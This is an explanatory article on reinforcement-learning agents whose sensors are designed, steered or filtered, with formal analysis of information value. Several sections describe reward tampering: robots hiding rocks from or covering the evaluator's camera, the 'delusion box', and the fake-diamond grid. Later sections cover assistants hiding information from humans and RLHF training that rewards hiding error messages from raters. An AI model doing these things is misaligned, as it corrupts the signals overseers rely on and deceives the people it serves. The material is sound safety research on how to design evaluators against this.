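# Optimizing what an agent perceives: sensor co-design, active perception and tampering with reward inputs

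## Who decides what an agent observes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program, or the robot it controls, is called the agent, and the reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Most research in the field treats the agent's sensors as fixed. An engineer mounts the cameras, and the agent learns from whatever they record. A smaller body of work also optimizes what the agent perceives, by searching for better sensor designs, training robots to steer their own cameras, or training a network to discard most of an image before acting on the rest. This often improves performance, but the reward usually depends on some measurement of the world, and distorting that measurement can be an easier way to get a high score than doing the task well.

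*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy example in which an agent on a small grid pushes stones towards a goal area. Its reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the area minus the number of rocks. A physical version of the same task would have a robot arm, stones scattered on a workbench, a bin and a camera.

The state, s, is the whole situation at one moment: the position of every stone, the contents of the bin and the positions of the arm's joints. Each action leads to a new state. The policy, π, is the rule by which the robot turns what it receives into an action. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write that total as the sum of γ^t · r_t over all steps t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ is a number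 between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A typical algorithm alternates between trying out the current policy and shifting it towards the actions that led to more reward, sometimes thousands of times.

The robot receives an observation, o, rather than the state, s. For the bench robot, o is an image, and a stone behind the bin does not appear in it. Researchers call such a setting partially observable. A dusty diamond and a pale rock may also look identical from above, though only one of them belongs in the bin. Whitehead and Ballard named this problem perceptual aliasing, in which different states produce the same observation but call for different actions. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes their proposal for an agent that learns where to direct its attention as well as how to act. Memory also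 helps, so a policy may use the whole history of observations and actions.

All of this fits into one line:

o = O(s; φ)

The observation channel, O, is the whole process that turns a state into data, and φ stands for its settings, such as the camera's position, lens and direction, and which pixels a filter keeps. For a software agent, the channel includes the log files it reads.

### Four ways to set the channel

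A human designer usually fixes φ. For example, an engineer mounts a fixed camera above the bench, and only the policy is learned. *Metasensor* (Braccini, 2024) describes this as common practice in robotics, with sensors as "designer-imposed properties of the robot".

An outer loop can search over φ instead. *What if Eye...?* (Tiwary, Young and colleagues, 2025) used an evolutionary algorithm to propose simulated eyes and trained an agent from scratch with each one.

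The agent can also change φ by acting. In *ActiveWAM* (Wu, Ge and Li, 2026), one policy outputs the movements of the robot's two arms and the pan and tilt of its head camera. *SensorPerch* (Wu, Tong and Bhattacharjee, 2026) lets the robot place a camera away from its body. The camera module weighs about 200 grams and costs about $94, and the robot attaches it to a wall or window with a suction stand. The robot can then fold laundry elsewhere while still receiving images of a pot on the stove.

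Finally, a learned filter can select what the agent sees from a fixed stream. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020) gave their agents access to only a small fraction of each image. According to *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025), the filter cuts the image into patches, ranks them, and passes only the top few to the policy.

Real systems mix these approaches. In *EyeRobot 2.0* (Hari, Kerr and colleagues, 2026), the designers fixed one stereo camera between two robot arms, but the agent still chooses where to look. Software warps the camera's image to show what a pair of swivelling eyes would see from the same spot, and a learned policy continually decides where those virtual eyes point. Removing the usual wrist-mounted cameras cut the success rate of standard policies from 52% to 27%. With learned gaze and no wrist cameras, the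 robot matched wrist-camera policies on tasks where the wrist cameras had a clear view (69% against 64%) and more than doubled their success rate where the object in the gripper blocked that view (48% against 22%).

Whether a movable camera belongs to the agent or to its environment is mostly a matter of convention. Meinert and colleagues treat sensors as part of the environment, which makes looking one more kind of action. They note that, as a result, an observer cannot tell from a robot's actions alone whether it is moving around an obstacle to gather information, to pursue its goal, or both.

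Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, trace the idea of letting a machine control its own sensors to J. Martin Tenenbaum's 1970 dissertation, about a vision system that adjusted its camera as part of recognizing what was in front of it. The idea became a research programme in the late 1980s. In 1988, Ruzena Bajcsy defined active perception as a problem of intelligent data acquisition, in which the system's current interpretation of its data determines what it measures next. That same year, Yiannis Aloimonos and two co-authors called an observer active if it controls the geometry of its sensors to improve "the quality of the perceptual results". Dana Ballard added in 1991 that controlling gaze simplifies other tasks, since a robot that keeps its gaze fixed on a target can steer relative to it. The 2016 definition is stricter. It requires an active perceiver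 to know why it wishes to sense and then to choose what to perceive and how, when and where, which rules out a security camera that sweeps left and right on a timer.

Work that searches over the sensors themselves forms a separate and smaller literature. Gordon Pask tried to evolve physical sensors in 1958, and Braccini finds few successors apart from Adrian Thompson's evolved hardware. Most later work, from Balakrishnan and Honavar's in 1996 onwards, has chosen sensor positions, ranges and types from options the designer supplied. *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics* (Sofge, Potter and colleagues, 2007) describes one such case, in which Bugajska and Schultz evolved range sensors and controllers together for simulated aircraft that had to cross a forest without hitting the trees.

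### Searching for a channel and a policy together

A camera position is only as good as the best use a robot can make of it. This gives co-design, the joint optimization of channel and policy, its two-level form. Let J(φ, π) be the expected score of policy π with channel settings φ. Then the best settings are

φ* = argmax_φ [ max_π J(φ, π) ]

The inner maximum is ordinary reinforcement learning, run from scratch for each candidate φ. The outer maximum is a search over designs, often an evolutionary one. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, scores each one, discards the worst, makes randomly altered copies of the rest, and repeats until the budget runs out. It requires only a score for each candidate.

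*Adaptive Sensing beyond Non-Adaptive Information Limits* (Keshvari, Tuxbury and Lin, 2026) describes a case where choosing a sensor first and training the policy afterwards fails. The sensor has a physical geometry, fixed at manufacture, and a measurement policy that decides after each reading what to measure next. One shortcut is to choose the geometry for which perfect advance knowledge of the answer would give the largest improvement over a measurement schedule fixed before any readings. This favours extreme geometries whose advantage no real policy can achieve. In a simulated radar search, it reduced the value that an adaptive policy could reach by a factor of 2.8.

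The two-level form takes a lot of compute, and shortening the inner loop changes which designs win. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning*, trained simulated soft robots to carry a box for 3,000 rounds, where earlier work often stopped at 1,000. At round 1,000, one body was ahead of another that learned more slowly, but by the end the slower learner was far ahead. Across the high-performing bodies, speed of learning and final performance had almost no correlation (0.05). The study covered bodies, not sensors, but the same argument applies to sensors. An outer loop that compared designs after too little training would pick the camera that makes learning quick over the one that would eventually perform better.

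A more serious condition concerns how designs are scored. Newatia, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Co-Design Gym*, a benchmark of co-design problems, that the best achievable joint score can never fall below the best score with any one fixed design, because the joint search includes every fixed design. An algorithm with a limited budget may still find a worse solution. The guarantee holds only if each pair of design and policy is "evaluated in exactly the same way", which is easy to arrange for legs and grippers but may fail for sensors. If the camera being designed also counts the stones, each φ counts them differently, and a rise in J no longer shows that more diamonds reached the bin.

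### The evaluator has a channel too

The evaluator is whatever computes J, whether that is a reward function, a fitness test or a person. In a simulator, the evaluator can simply read the count from memory, because the program that moves the stones also stores their positions. On a real bench, nobody can read s. Lee and colleagues note that robot researchers have relied on people who label each attempt by hand, or on hand-written reward rules that break easily. They instead use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text, to grade the video of an attempt from 1 to 5. They tested 22 such models on 2,831 episodes from real robots, and none did well across all the tasks. In their simulated tests, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

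The agent acts on one observation channel, o_A = O_A(s; φ_A), and the evaluator computes the reward from a second, o_E = O_E(s; φ_E). How the two relate depends on how the system is wired.

Suppose the bench robot and its evaluator share one camera. The bin holds three diamonds and two rocks, so the true score is one. If the robot pans until the rocks are out of the frame, the evaluator gives a score of three. Active perception relies on this kind of movement, and the hardware does not distinguish movements that inform the robot from those that inflate the score. However, a robot that spoils the picture also spoils its own view of the stones it has yet to find, which gives it a reason not to. Everitt and colleagues observe that this deterrent disappears once the agent and the reward function use different observations.

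Suppose a second camera is fixed over the bin, behind glass, and the evaluator reads only that one. The robot can then point its own camera anywhere without changing the score, but it can still change the scene. If it piles the diamonds on top of the rocks, the overhead view shows three diamonds again, although φ_E has not changed. Current evaluators perform poorly when a view leaves out what matters. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 1,117 videos of real robots at work, from up to three cameras, labelled whether each view was sufficient to judge the task, and ran 27 evaluators on the videos. The strongest could rank whole attempts well enough to choose among them, but none gave any signal when the decisive view was missing.

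The two-camera arrangement loses its protection if the robot's arm can touch both cameras. The robot can then keep a clear view for itself while turning the evaluator's camera to the wall or hanging a photograph of diamonds in front of it. The robot that Wu and colleagues built for *SensorPerch* has the necessary skill, since it routinely takes cameras down and puts them up elsewhere. Those cameras serve the robot's own tasks, but if a laboratory ran its reward model on such a feed, the robot would control the evaluator's input.

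An optimizer can also change the evaluator's input without a robot touching the camera. If the agent and the evaluator share a single camera, and an outer loop selects its position by score, the loop will favour positions from which the rocks in the bin are not visible.

An evaluator can misjudge a clear picture, so some inflated scores have nothing to do with the channel. Liang and colleagues cite a study, CriticHack, in which training a policy against a frozen learned reward could raise both task success and the number of failures involving the wrong object. In the bench example, that would mean more diamonds but also more rocks. A better evaluator might fix this problem, but better cameras would not.

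The gaze training in *EyeRobot 2.0* avoids the channel problem by scoring the policy against recorded human demonstrations. The reward for looking somewhere is how closely the arm movement that the policy then predicts matches the operator's recorded movement. A change of gaze alters what the policy receives but not the recording. The bench robot with its one panning camera has no such fixed reference, so its score could keep rising while the bin still holds the same five stones. Any study in which an optimizer affects the observation channel therefore raises the question of where the evaluator computes the score and whether the optimizer can change what arrives there.

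## What formal models say about informing and tampering

The value of a better sensor depends on where the evaluator computes the score. The difference is easy to calculate in a simpler version of the bench robot's job. Stones arrive one at a time, half diamonds and half rocks, and the robot either drops each stone into the bin or leaves it. A diamond in the bin earns +1, a rock in the bin earns −1, and a stone left behind earns 0. The designer can fit one of three sensors. Sensor A correctly identifies 80% of the stones of each kind, sensor B correctly identifies 95%, and sensor C shows every stone as a diamond.

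### What makes one sensor more informative

B is the better instrument, and we can define "better" without mentioning the robot's task. Suppose someone rolls a die after each reading from B and reverses the reading if the die shows a six. The altered reading is right 80% of the time (5/6 × 0.95 + 1/6 × 0.05), the same as a reading from A. Anyone with B can therefore produce A's readings, but no amount of processing can turn A's readings into B's, because it can't recover what A got wrong. Producing C's readings is even easier, since it only requires writing "diamond" whatever the real reading is.

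Statisticians call this kind of degradation garbling. Suppose a sensor gives reading s with probability σ(s | θ) when the true state is θ. Another sensor, σ′, is a garbling of σ if some fixed rule γ turns readings of σ into readings of σ′:

σ′(s′ | θ) = Σₛ γ(s′ | s) · σ(s | θ), for every θ

The rule may be random, but it cannot depend on θ, because whoever applies it sees only the reading. One sensor is more informative than another if the second is a garbling of the first but the first is not a garbling of the second.

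The mathematician David Blackwell, in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), worked out what this ordering means for decisions. Two years later, in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he removed a restriction to experiments with finitely many outcomes. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, states the result as an equivalence between three conditions:

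- σ′ is a garbling of σ.
- Every strategy open to someone with σ′ is also open to someone with σ.
- Every decision-maker who revises beliefs by the rules of probability does at least as well with σ, whatever their prior beliefs and whatever the payoffs.

One direction is easy to see from the die, since a robot with B can always imitate a robot with A. The more surprising converse is that if B serves at least as well as A for every possible set of payoffs, some recipe must exist for turning B's readings into A's.

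The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) point out that most pairs of sensors cannot be ranked this way. For example, a lenient sensor might recognize every diamond but show 40% of rocks as diamonds, while a strict one recognizes every rock but shows 40% of diamonds as rocks. Both classify 80% of stones correctly. If each rock in the bin subtracts half a point, the lenient sensor averages 0.40 points per stone and the strict one 0.30. If each rock subtracts two points, the lenient sensor's average falls to 0.10 and the strict one's stays at 0.30. Neither sensor is a garbling of the other, and a designer cannot choose between them on accuracy alone.

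### Why free information never hurts a lone decision-maker

Suppose the evaluator knows what each stone really is. With sensor A, the robot bins 40 diamonds and 10 rocks out of every 100 stones, for an average score of 0.30 per stone. With sensor B, it bins 47.5 diamonds and 2.5 rocks, for an average of 0.45. In general, the robot averages q − ½ with a sensor that identifies each kind of stone correctly with probability q. With sensor C, it averages 0 whether it bins everything or nothing.

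More information cannot lower the expected score here. Let u(a, θ) be the payoff of action a in state θ. A robot without a reading must choose one action for all stones. A robot with a reading s can choose the best action for each reading separately, so

E[ maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] ] ≥ maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

The left side can never be smaller, because the robot could ignore the reading and do what it would have done without it. Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after a 1967 paper by I. J. Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Janina Hosiasson. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that is itself uncertain. The same reasoning applies to sensors that differ only in noise. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) notes that garbling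 can lower expected utility or leave it unchanged, but never raise it.

In this task, a second, independent look at each stone through sensor A leaves the score at 0.30. If both looks show a diamond, the robot bins the stone as before. If they disagree, the stone is equally likely to be a diamond or not, so binning it gains nothing on average. A third look raises the score to about 0.40, because the robot can then go with the majority.

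The theorem assumes that looking carries no penalty and does not disturb the stones, and that the robot updates correctly and then picks the best action. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unrestricted claim false and examines the proof's presuppositions. The important presupposition for tampering is that the payoff, u(a, θ), depends only on the action a and the true state θ. The reading s affects the payoff only by influencing which action the robot picks.

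### When the reading feeds the reward

Everitt and colleagues drop that condition. In their model, the observation at time t is

Oₜ = O(Sₜ; Θₜ)

The parameters Θₜ replace φ and determine how the task-relevant features of the state appear in the observation. The reward function computes the reward from observations and actions, without access to Sₜ. The parameters have a time index because the agent's actions can change them.

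The parameters Θ describe the relationship between the diamonds in the bin and the diamonds in the picture, which depends on more than the camera's settings. A robot that holds a photograph in front of the lens changes this relationship without altering the camera. So does a robot that piles diamonds on top of rocks beneath an overhead camera.

Some changes to Θ are harmless. For example, an agent that turns its head changes what its observation shows, and the designer presumably expected it to. Everitt and colleagues therefore define tampering with the reward's input as pushing Θ outside the range of variation that the designer intended. Because this definition depends partly on what the designer intended, two people could disagree about whether the same robot, with the same equations, had tampered.

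A variant of the grid of rocks and diamonds illustrates the model. The agent sees only four tiles close to it, and the reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Two special tiles let the agent alter its own view. Visiting one adds a fake diamond to a visible tile, and visiting the other adds a fake rock. The fakes work like pictures taped to the camera lens, so they follow the agent, and trying to add a fifth clears them all. The agent could push the real diamond into the goal area, but it collects the most reward by visiting the fake-diamond tile until all four visible tiles show diamonds and then walking to the goal.

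The causal route in this example is

A₁ → Θ₂ → O₂ → R₂

The action changes the parameters, which change the observation, which changes the reward, and no stone has to move. Everitt and colleagues claim (Claim 6) that a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. They define an instrumental goal as an event that the agent can cause and that in turn increases its reward.

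### Reading incentives off a diagram

That route is part of a causal influence diagram, in which squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its rewards and circles everything else. Solid arrows show causal influence, and dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

Everitt and colleagues use two rules to read incentives from such a diagram. First, an agent can have an instrumental goal to influence something only if that thing lies on a directed path from one of the agent's decisions to a reward. Second, if every path from an observation to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence the observation is to make it more informative about something else.

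Take the sorting robot when the evaluator counts the real contents of the bin. An observation can then affect the reward only through what the robot does next:

O₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The robot may have a reason to wipe its lens or move closer to a stone, but not to tape a picture of a diamond to the lens, because the picture would only lead it to bin the wrong stones. Seeking information can still be harmful. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. When the evaluator scores the observation itself, the diagram gains a direct arrow from O₂ to R₂, and the rule no longer excludes tampering.

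An arrow in the diagram means that one quantity can depend on another, but the actual dependence may be zero. If an episode in the diamond grid ended before the agent could reach the fake-diamond tile, tampering would earn nothing, yet the diagram would have the same arrows. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one exists, which is why Claim 6 includes the word "may". Finding out whether an incentive exists in a particular case requires calculating the payoffs.

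### Three sensors, three evaluators

The table shows the sorting robot's average score per stone with each sensor, when the robot does whatever scores best.

| Sensor | Evaluator knows the true stone | Evaluator reads the robot's own sensor | Evaluator reads a separate 90% accurate camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (80% accurate) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B (95% accurate) | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| C (always "diamond") | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

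When the evaluator reads the robot's own sensor, the robot bins every stone that the sensor shows as a diamond and earns +1 for each. The score is the share of stones that the sensor shows as diamonds. With A, 40% of all stones are diamonds shown as diamonds, and 10% are rocks shown as diamonds. With B, the figures are 47.5% and 2.5%. Both sensors score 0.50, as would one that guessed at random, so the money spent on B's extra accuracy does not raise the score. C shows every stone as a diamond, so it scores 1.00 even though half the stones in the bin are rocks.

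The robot cannot affect the separate camera, whose errors are independent of those of the robot's sensor. The camera shows a diamond correctly 90% of the time, so a diamond in the bin scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and a rock scores −0.8. Every score shrinks by a fifth, and the ranking stays the same. A camera that is right only 60% of the time would give 0.06, 0.09 and 0. Those differences are small enough to miss in a short trial, but with enough stones the evaluator would still pick B.

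The independence of the camera's errors matters more here than its accuracy. Suppose the 90% accurate camera misclassifies only stones that sensor A also misclassifies, perhaps because both misread the same pale rocks and dusty diamonds. Half of the rocks that A mistakes for diamonds then also pass the camera. A's score rises from 0.24 to 0.40, above B's 0.36 if B's errors remain independent of the camera's. The evaluator then prefers A, the worse sensor, even though nobody has tampered with the camera.

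Partial checking can also fall short. If the evaluator inspects a random share of the stones directly and relies on the robot's own sensor for the rest, B overtakes C only when that share exceeds about 53%.

### Shared and separate channels

When the agent and the reward function share an observation, the agent has a reason not to corrupt it, because it needs the information to choose its later actions. In the diagram, this reason corresponds to the paths from an observation through the agent's later actions to later rewards. Everitt and colleagues describe the incentive to tamper as somewhat curtailed, which is fair, because the best policy in their diamond grid is still to cover the view with fakes, even though the observation is shared. Covering the view does little harm to an agent that already knows the way to the goal area, since it doesn't need to see much.

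The idea of this trade-off goes back to Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), which studies idealized agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent has a "delusion box", a device that passes every observation through a function d before the agent receives it. The agent writes d itself, as part of its action, and d initially leaves observations unchanged.

Their reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as one component of the observation, so it can program the box to replace that component with 1, the maximum. Ring and Orseau argue that it will do so, at the latest, once it believes the box exists with probability greater than

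1 / (2 − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. If ordinary work earns 0.5 per step, the agent switches by the time it is two-thirds sure. If ordinary work earns 0.9, it may hold out until it is 91% sure. An agent that seeks a goal defined by observations will fake the observations if that is quicker than reaching the goal. An agent that seeks to predict its inputs will feed itself a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, since it learns nothing about the outside world from inputs that it wrote itself. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) cautions that these arguments are not complete proofs, although Ring and Orseau wrote them in formal style.

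The box also shows that sharing a channel restrains an agent when tampering would destroy the observations it learns from. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to overwrite those observations, so tampering blinds them. The reward-seeker can overwrite the reward component and still observe everything else. Sending reward and observations through a single channel therefore offers little protection if the agent can edit one part of the signal without changing the rest.

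In the extended version of Ring and Orseau's model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code. This makes it riskier for an agent to blind itself, because it can no longer see threats coming. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent may first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding or by eliminating threats, and use the delusion box afterwards. The need for information would then delay the tampering, but the agent would still have a motive to tamper.

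Separate channels remove even this restraint, so their value depends on whether the robot can influence the evaluator's channel. If no directed path leads from the robot's actions to that channel's parameters, tampering with them cannot be an instrumental goal, however capable the robot is. If such a path exists, separate channels can be worse than a shared one. Everitt and colleagues also propose computing reward from the agent's whole history or from its beliefs about the world.

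### From an agent's actions to a search over sensors

Everitt and colleagues model an agent that acts and collects reward in the same environment, step by step within an episode. They do not model an outer loop that chooses sensors between episodes, so applying their path analysis to one is an inference, though a fairly small one. In this loop, the choice of channel settings φ is the decision and the design's score J is the reward. If the evaluator reads the candidate sensor, a path leads from φ through the observation to J without passing through anything the robot does. The outer loop can then raise J by changing the readings alone. Offered A, B and C, it would choose C by comparing their scores and keeping the highest, which requires no plan or understanding of cameras.

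The definition of tampering fits this case awkwardly. The designer listed C as an option, so choosing it does not take the sensor outside any written range, but it is clearly not what the designer wanted. A search over sensors therefore needs an explicit statement of which distortions are acceptable, whereas a designer who installs one camera can leave that unstated.

The rule about informing assumes that the same decision-maker influences the observation and chooses the later actions. In co-design, separate loops make these choices. If both loops use the same score and the inner loop finds the best policy for it, the two together behave like a single optimizer. When the evaluator knows the true state, that optimizer never gains by replacing a sensor with a garbled version of it. If the inner loop stops too early, this guarantee can fail even without tampering.

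### When a helpful assistant hides information

People, too, sometimes make better decisions with less information, and someone who knows this may withhold information for their benefit. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) analyse the simplest version of this situation, with one human and one AI assistant. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function, and each may see things that the other cannot. Because they share the same reward, a conflict of interest cannot explain why the assistant would hide anything.

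Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action observation-interfering if another available action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but would give the human a strictly more informative observation under Blackwell's ordering. The definition excludes ordinary trade-offs because the two actions must have the same effect. For example, an assistant that blocks someone's view while carrying a sofa through a doorway is not interfering if it has no other way to get the sofa through.

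In their baseline example, the assistant has no reason to hide information from the human. It installs CUDA, software for running computations on graphics chips, on a remote machine with logging turned off. The installation works half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Without logs, the human's best choice is not to run it, which earns 0. If the assistant turns logging back on, the human runs the experiment only when the installation worked and earns 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that whenever the assistant knows nothing that the human does not, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions.

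This changes when the assistant has private knowledge. The human now asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the other software on the machine. The assistant cannot send a message, but it can delete entries from the list. Its best option is to delete the incompatible versions, so that any version the human then picks will work. Deleting an entry is interference by the definition above, and every optimal pair of policies in this game requires it.

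Emmons and colleagues reconcile this with Good's theorem, even though a full list seems to contain more information than a shortened one, by comparing whole policies instead of single actions. Deleting entries loses information if the human knows only that some are missing. But if the human knows that the assistant deletes exactly the incompatible versions, the short list shows which versions are compatible, which the full list would not have done. Emmons and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant does not interfere at the level of its whole policy. The proof uses the same main idea as the die example. If a more informative policy is available, the assistant can switch to it, and the human can garble the better observations and act as before, so neither does worse.

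If the assistant can send the human unrestricted messages, it also has no need to delete anything. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this is enough in practice, because reading messages takes time and people and assistants do not always understand each other.

The theorem about whole policies shows only that some optimal pair exists, and the human's half may be a policy no real person would follow. With a real person, the assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose a human chooses between two computers on a cluster, both with ordinary processors and no graphics chips. The human cares a lot about whether a machine has graphics chips and only a little about the processor brand. The assistant will later have to book a machine for the human. If it disguises one of the two as a graphics machine, the human's choice reveals the preference that matters. The human could reveal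 it without the disguise by agreeing that picking the left-hand machine means "I prefer graphics chips", but people who simply pick the machine they like better will not do that. With such a human, the assistant's best response includes interference even when judged as a whole policy. If both sides can send each other messages, the assistant no longer needs to interfere to learn the preference.

The last incentive comes from human error. Emmons and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which a person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected value), so mistakes are more common when options are close in value and less common when β is larger. In one example, a human must choose between two command-line flags. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The full manual page reveals which flag is better and by how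 much. A short summary reveals only which is better, so the better flag's expected value is 4. With β = 1, a human who reads the summary picks the better flag about 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. A human who reads the manual almost always picks the better flag when it is worth 7 but does so only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, for an average of 3.86. The human therefore does slightly better with the summary, even though neither party has any private information.

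A small simulation combines private knowledge with human error. A human chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random attributes, and sees only one attribute of each. The assistant sees the other attribute for some of the products and can hide products from the human. When the human chooses almost at random, the assistant should hide four of the five and in effect make the choice. With a more careful human, hiding products does more harm because it wastes what the human knows. An assistant with no private observations does worse the more products it hides. This is one stylized game with a simulated human, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

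In all of these cases the score is the human's actual payoff, and the interference raises it. The incentive is different when the score is the human's judgement. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model towards behaviour that people rate highly, and Emmons and colleagues cite a result by Lang and colleagues (2024) that such training can reward a system for hiding error messages from the person rating it. In the CUDA example, the assistant turns the logs on because a failed experiment lowers its payoff as much as the human's. An assistant rewarded for how well the installation appeared to go could score higher by leaving them off.

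## Simulations that evolve or learn sensors with behaviour

For the sorting robot, the most accurate sensor scored best when the evaluator had access to each stone's true type. A simulator can easily provide this information, but researchers mostly use simulators because they can't build thousands of cameras to find out which one works. As a side effect, a distorted sensor cannot raise its own score in most of these studies. One study of cameras for self-driving cars is a partial exception.

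### Evolving eyes from a single photoreceptor

In *What if Eye...?*, Tiwary and colleagues simulate the evolution of vision under conditions they choose. Their agent is a small sphere that controls its speed and heading and has eyes spaced along its equator. It has three groups of genes. Morphological genes set the number of eyes, how far around the body they spread and each eye's field of view. Optical genes set the size of the pupil and the shape and refractive index of any material in it. Neural genes set the size of the agent's neural network and how many past images it receives. The genes allow more than 10²⁰ combinations, but each experiment varies only some of the genes.

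The outer loop is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), an algorithm that draws 16 designs per generation from a bell-shaped distribution over the genes. After scoring them, it moves the centre of the distribution towards the best designs and stretches the distribution along the directions that brought improvement. If more eyes and fewer receptors per eye do well together, later generations vary the two in that combination. A run lasts 50 to 100 generations.

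The inner loop trains a new network for each design, using proximal policy optimization (PPO) for up to a million steps. PPO makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and it limits how much each update can change the policy, so that one batch of unusually good results can't undo what the agent has already learned. The design's fitness is the trained agent's average score over six evaluation episodes. The next generation inherits eyes but no network weights, so every agent learns to see from scratch.

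Every run started from variations on an agent with one eye, one photoreceptor and a 45° field of view. In the navigation task, the agent had to get through a maze of striped walls quickly without hitting them. At first, populations evolved many single-receptor eyes, like the units of an insect's compound eye. From about generation 15, many agents evolved fewer eyes with more receptors each, and the populations converged on seven eyes spread around the body, with four receptors each (28 in total). In the detection task, the agent had to pick out the "food" from three spheres that differed only in the rotation of a fine pattern. Those populations converged on two forward-facing eyes of 15 by 15 receptors (450 in total).

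The maze result changed between versions. In their preprint, Tiwary and colleagues reported ten eyes and compared them to the eyes of bees. The text gives each eye four receptors, but a figure caption gives sixteen. The published version reports seven eyes and compares them to the "eyelets" of strepsipterans, an unusual group of insects. Most insects have true compound eyes, in which each unit captures a single point of the image. Tiwary and colleagues suspect that their simulator lacks the effects that make those eyes successful, such as the pooling of signals between neighbouring units. Both versions report the broader contrast between scattered coarse eyes and a few sharp ones.

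A second experiment kept the two 15-by-15 eyes and let only the optics vary. The simulator computes each image roughly as

image = r² × (scene blurred by the pupil and lens) + noise

where r is the radius of the pupil. A smaller pupil gives a sharper image, but the light falls with the square of r while the noise stays the same. When only the pupil could change, it shrank almost to a pinhole and progress stalled, with agents finding food mainly by bumping into it. After 30 generations, Tiwary and colleagues also let a 4-by-4 grid of surface heights in the pupil vary, along with its refractive index. Scores dipped at first, because the initial shapes were random. By generation 50 the surface was slightly convex, and it later became a proper lens behind a wide pupil. By generation 130 the best agents found food reliably.

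The score contained no term for sharpness, so selection for finding food was enough to shape a lens. However, the simulator supplied the transparent material and put it in the right place, so the experiment cannot explain how animals came to have such material in their eyes.

In the third experiment, Tiwary and colleagues varied the sharpness of the eyes, the size of the network and the length of its memory without using evolution, and measured performance for each combination. Performance improved with network size along a power law, with fitted exponents of 0.69 for navigation, 0.74 for detection and 0.59 for tracking (detection with moving spheres). Larger networks stopped helping when the eyes were too coarse, as Blackwell's ordering would suggest. Detection needed the sharpest eyes. A longer memory could partly make up for a smaller network, especially in tracking.

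The agent's eyes do not appear in the formula for its reward. In the detection task, the reward at step t is

Rₜ = λ(dₜ₋₁ − dₜ) + w_g + w_a + w_c

where dₜ is the true distance to the food, λ is a scaling factor, and the other terms reward reaching the food and penalize touching a decoy or a wall. The fitness test uses the same formula with larger weights, +10 for food and −10 for a decoy. The physics engine supplies all of these quantities. An eye that showed food everywhere would send its owner into decoys at a cost of 10 points each, so the outer loop would discard it.

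In MIT Media Lab's *Why have so many different eyes evolved?*, Lauren Sumner-Rooney, an evolutionary biologist who was not involved in the work, praises it for including how creatures learn about their world, whereas older models simulated vision in isolation. This fairly describes what the inner loop adds. The inner loop also means the search requires a lot of computation, and a run of a few thousand designs covers a tiny fraction of the 10²⁰ possibilities.

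### Trying every position for two light sensors

Powers, Grindle and colleagues (2021), in *A good body is all you need*, chose a problem small enough to search exhaustively. Their simulated robot is a square with two wheels and two light sensors, and its whole controller consists of two numbers, w₁ and w₂. If the sensors read s₁ and s₂, then

speed = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂) / 2

rate of turning = w₁s₁ − w₂s₂

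The robot must reach a lamp from four starting points with the same two controller weights. Each of its two sensors can sit in any of 81 places on its back, which gives 6,561 layouts. Each weight can take 121 values, which gives 14,641 controllers. Powers and colleagues simulated all 96 million combinations of layout and controller.

With the obvious layout of one sensor at each front corner, 0.18% of the controllers (about 26) reached the lamp from all four starting points, compared with 12% (about 1,770) with the best layout. *Exploring the Effects of Robotic Design on Learning and Neural Control* (Powers, 2021) describes an earlier version of the sweep, in which the counts were 57 and 2,255. The best layout in that version, which few engineers would have tried, had one sensor on the front edge and one on the back edge, offset to opposite sides.

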